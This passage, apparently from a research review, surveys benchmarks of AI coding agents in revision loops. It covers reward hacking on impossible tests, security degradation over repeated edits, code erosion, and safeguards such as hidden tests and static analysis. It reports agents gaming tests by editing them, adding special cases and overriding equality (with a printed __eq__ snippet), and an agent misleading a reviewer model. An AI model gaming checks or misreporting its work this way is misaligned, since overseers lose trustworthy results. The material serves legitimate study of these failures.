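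More rounds can also improve results on hidden tests. *RepoMod-Bench* (2026) had Claude Code translate ten software projects in five sessions, each starting from the previous session's code. The average pass rate on hidden tests rose from 66.6 to 77.6 per cent. The experiment was preliminary, but it shows that repeated work on the same code does not always produce overfitting, at least when the first version is incomplete.

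### What a gap does and doesn't prove

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures reward hacking, or earning a high score without doing the intended task, as the gap between visible and hidden test results. The visible tests check features one at a time, while the hidden tests combine them as a user would. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but a gap remained, and it was larger for smaller models.

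However, combining features is harder than using them separately, so an agent making an honest effort could show the same gap. *Countdown-Code* (2026) states that failing hidden tests after passing visible ones is not, by itself, evidence of reward hacking. Its monitor instead checks for copied test values and hard-coded answers.

*OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of long engineering tasks, uses good reference solutions as a control. If a reference solution also scores lower on the hidden cases, those cases are harder. On a task about designing concrete buildings, the agents' scores dropped 0.107 reward points more on the hidden cases than those of the best known designs. About half of that excess was associated with building size, which counted for more in the hidden set. Overfitting was clearer in other tasks. One agent had to speed up MicroPython, a small version of Python, and built shortcuts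 for individual practice programs instead of improving the interpreter.

### Tests that contradict the specification

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, removed the ambiguity by making the tests impossible to pass honestly. They took 349 tasks from SWE-bench and 103 hard problems from LiveCodeBench and had a model alter the tests. In the one-off version, one expected value is wrong. In the conflicting version, the tests require two different results for the same input. The researchers instructed the agents to follow the specification, not to modify the tests, and to stop and report any test that contradicted the specification, so any pass violates the instructions.

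On the altered SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the one-off version and 54 per cent of the conflicting version. It passed only 2.9 per cent of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems. The conflicting version is a cleaner measure because an agent might mistake a single wrong value for the real requirement, but no ordinary program can return two different answers for the same input.

Some agents found a way around even that. They edited the tests, added special cases, counted calls so that the second gave a different answer from the first, or changed what "equal" means:

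```python
class Count(int):
    def __eq__(self, other):
        return True
```

If `count_long` returns a `Count`, a test that expects 1 and a test that expects 2 both pass. GPT-5 used this trick in a Django task. Claude models mostly edited the tests.

The agents could submit up to ten times and received feedback about failed tests. Averaged over the models, allowing several submissions using this feedback instead of just one raised the pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80 to 83 per cent. It also raised the cheating rate on the conflicting version, whose tasks are impossible, from 33 to 38 per cent.

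These rates don't measure how often agents cheat in everyday work, where most tests agree with the specification. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, comes closer because it tests agents on ordinary tasks. Across 25 scenarios, the rates ranged from under 1 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to more than 60 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8 per cent of runs. The scenarios aren't limited to coding, so the figures are only a rough guide to revision loops, but they show that the risk depends heavily on the model.

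### Security over repeated revisions

Even when a model doesn't cheat, its code can get worse in ways that no test checks. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) started with ten C and Java programs that had no known vulnerabilities and asked GPT-4o to improve each one ten times. The model received only the latest version of the program and one of four kinds of request, with no execution feedback.

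| Request | Vulnerabilities found over ten rounds |
|---|---|
| Add features | 158 |
| Make it faster or use less memory | 124 |
| "Make it better" | 67 |
| Improve security | 38 |

Critical vulnerabilities rose by 37.6 per cent after five rounds of revision. The starting programs had none, so the increase must be relative to a later version, probably the first revision. When asked to make one program faster, the model removed its memory bounds checks in round one, and by round seven the program could use memory it had already released. Part of the rise may come from longer programs, since vulnerabilities increased along with complexity.

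*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar experiment on 24 programs, again with requests and no execution feedback. After ten rounds with GPT-4o, the code had more vulnerabilities than at the start in 43.7 per cent of runs. For three models, including GPT-5 Nano and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number of serious vulnerabilities rose in 4 to 11 per cent of runs.

Neither result is much evidence about a correction loop that stops when its tests pass. Such a loop would leave a working program unchanged, but a model that must "improve" the program ten times has to change something.

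*Does Fixing Break Security?* is closer to a correction loop, because the model repaired infrastructure code using reports from validators. The validators inspect the code without deploying it, so their reports are not strictly execution feedback. In 13.8 per cent of the runs, at least one security check went from passing to failing. This includes the 2,639 failures mentioned in the first section, but it overstates the losses, because it also counts checks that passed on one storage bucket and failed on another both before and after the repair. A stricter count, limited to checks that went from passing everywhere to failing everywhere, gives 3.3 per cent of runs. It misses cases where only one of two buckets became insecure, so the true figure probably lies between the two.

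The loop also fixed more security checks than it broke. The average pass rate rose from 73 per cent for the first drafts to 83 per cent after three rounds and then barely changed. Programs that passed everything left the loop early, so the later averages cover the harder cases. Security feedback therefore seems to have improved the properties it covered, unlike the loops that only asked for changes.

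### Length, duplication and tangled functions

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measures how the structure of code changes as agents repeatedly extend their own programs. The benchmark has 36 problems with 196 steps in total. At each step, the agent gets a new specification and the code it wrote before, but never sees the tests or their results. In one problem, the agent must build a search tool for Python files, then add two more languages, pattern matching, automatic fixes and, finally, three more languages.

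They track two measures. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or match known wasteful patterns. Erosion is the share of the program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. Each function f has a mass of

$$\text{mass}(f) = \text{CC}(f)\times\sqrt{\text{lines}(f)},$$

where CC, the cyclomatic complexity, counts the independent paths through the function. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a CC above 10. For example, a function with a CC of 12 and 64 lines has a mass of 96. If the program also has three functions with a CC of 4 and 16 lines each, they add 48, and erosion is 96/144, or 67 per cent. If the agent keeps adding branches to the large function until it has a CC of 20 and 100 lines, erosion rises to 81 per cent.

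Erosion increased in 77 per cent of the runs and verbosity in 75.5 per cent. Some increase is natural as a program gains features, so Orlanski, Roy and colleagues also measured 473 open-source Python projects. The agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose and twice as eroded as the code in those projects, and it deteriorated faster. No agent solved any problem completely, and the best agent, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8 per cent of the steps.

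Asking for cleaner code improved the code's initial quality but did not slow its decline. It also raised the cost per step by 12 per cent on average and lowered correctness by 2.3 points.

This evidence concerns requests to extend code, not repairs based on error messages. Fixing one wrong comparison adds almost nothing to a program, and in the animation experiment, extra rounds changed the similarity to the reference code by less than a point. The findings matter more for an agent that both adds features and repairs them over many sessions.

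### Hidden tests and limits on what the agent can change

Hiding the tests reduced cheating on ImpossibleBench to almost nothing, but agents also solved fewer of the original tasks. *You Don't Need Public Tests to Generate Correct Code* (2026) found a similar trade-off on 37 hard problems. With Gemini 3 Flash, a method that ignored the public tests had a smaller gap between public and private test results than one that used them, but solved fewer problems.

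A compromise is to show the agent some tests and hold back others. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, holds back about 30 per cent of each problem's tests without telling the agent. The held-back tests should be used only to accept or reject the final program. If the loop keeps revising until they pass, it may stop at a wrong program that happens to pass them. If each wrong program had a 5 per cent chance of passing, ten independent tries would have about a 40 per cent chance of producing at least one that did. This can happen even if the agent never sees the tests. When Ahmed and colleagues withheld the test and told Claude only whether its repair had passed, 8 of the 14 repairs that newly passed were still wrong.

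But showing agents the tests for existing behaviour can prevent damage. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), agents added a series of features to code written by people or other agents. Seeing the tests for earlier features raised their scores by 4 to 5 percentage points on both kinds of code, though part of the gain came from function names that the tests revealed.

Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them, but not from adding special cases, and preserved most of the agents' legitimate performance on SWE-bench. Letting agents flag a task for human attention and end the run was more effective for some models. It cut GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting version of SWE-bench from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12, but changed Claude Opus 4.1's much less. Strict instructions cut GPT-5's rate from 92 to 1 per cent on the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems,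 but only from 66 to 54 per cent on SWE-bench.

### Static analysis as a second check

Chen, Bian and colleagues compared several safeguards using GPT-5 Nano. A static analyser counted serious vulnerabilities, and Claude Opus 4.5 looked for security faults that the analyser can't detect, such as a deleted validation function. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended with more faults than they started with.

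| A revision must | More faults according to the analyser | More faults according to Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Meet no condition | 11.5 | 12.5 |
| Pass the tests | 10.4 | 22.9 |
| Add no vulnerability the analyser detects | 0.0 | 20.8 |
| Meet both conditions | 0.0 | 12.5 |
| Meet both, keep protected code and stay within a size limit | 0.0 | 2.1 |

The zeros are guaranteed because the system rejected every revision that would have raised the count. Claude's review is more informative, and by that measure neither tests nor static analysis helped. Chen, Bian and colleagues suggest that passing a scan encourages a model to make larger changes, but the total lines changed were almost the same with the analyser as without it. The rise from 12.5 to 20.8 per cent may also be due to chance. The percentages are consistent with 96 runs per method, which would make the difference about 1.6 standard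 errors.

The last row adds a list of code that revisions must keep, such as input validation and permission checks. This list would have blocked one revision in which the model, asked to simplify the code, deleted `validate_user_input`. When the full system rejected a revision, it also gave the model the reason. The drawback of the safeguards was that the system completed only 77 per cent of the requested changes.

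### Smaller edits and human review

Limiting the size of edits might help, but the evidence is weak. In *Does Fixing Break Security?*, rounds that broke a security check changed 140 lines on average, compared with 54 for other rounds. Most of the breakages occurred when the model added, removed or renamed whole blocks. But the edits may have been larger because the repairs were harder, and the study did not test a limit. Chen, Bian and colleagues included a limit in their full system but did not test it separately. One of their simpler safeguards, requiring revisions to pass the tests, led to far fewer changed lines than having no safeguard. But among the simpler safeguards, it had the highest share of runs in which Claude's review found new faults.

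Limiting edits can also backfire, as it did when Wang-Lin and colleagues restricted models to single-block edits. It seems safer to let the model make whatever change the repair needs and have the system flag unusually large edits for review.

Shukla and colleagues recommend that a person review the code between rounds, but they deliberately excluded human review from their experiment, so it doesn't show how much this would help. Using another model as the reviewer is cheaper but unreliable. On the altered SWE-bench tasks, Claude models detected only 42 to 65 per cent of the cheating. In one case, an agent kept using outdated settings that it had been instructed to replace, and the reviewer accepted its explanation that this preserved "backward compatibility". A person with little time could start with the changes that tests are least likely to catch: edited tests, new `except` clauses, special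 cases for particular inputs and deleted checks.
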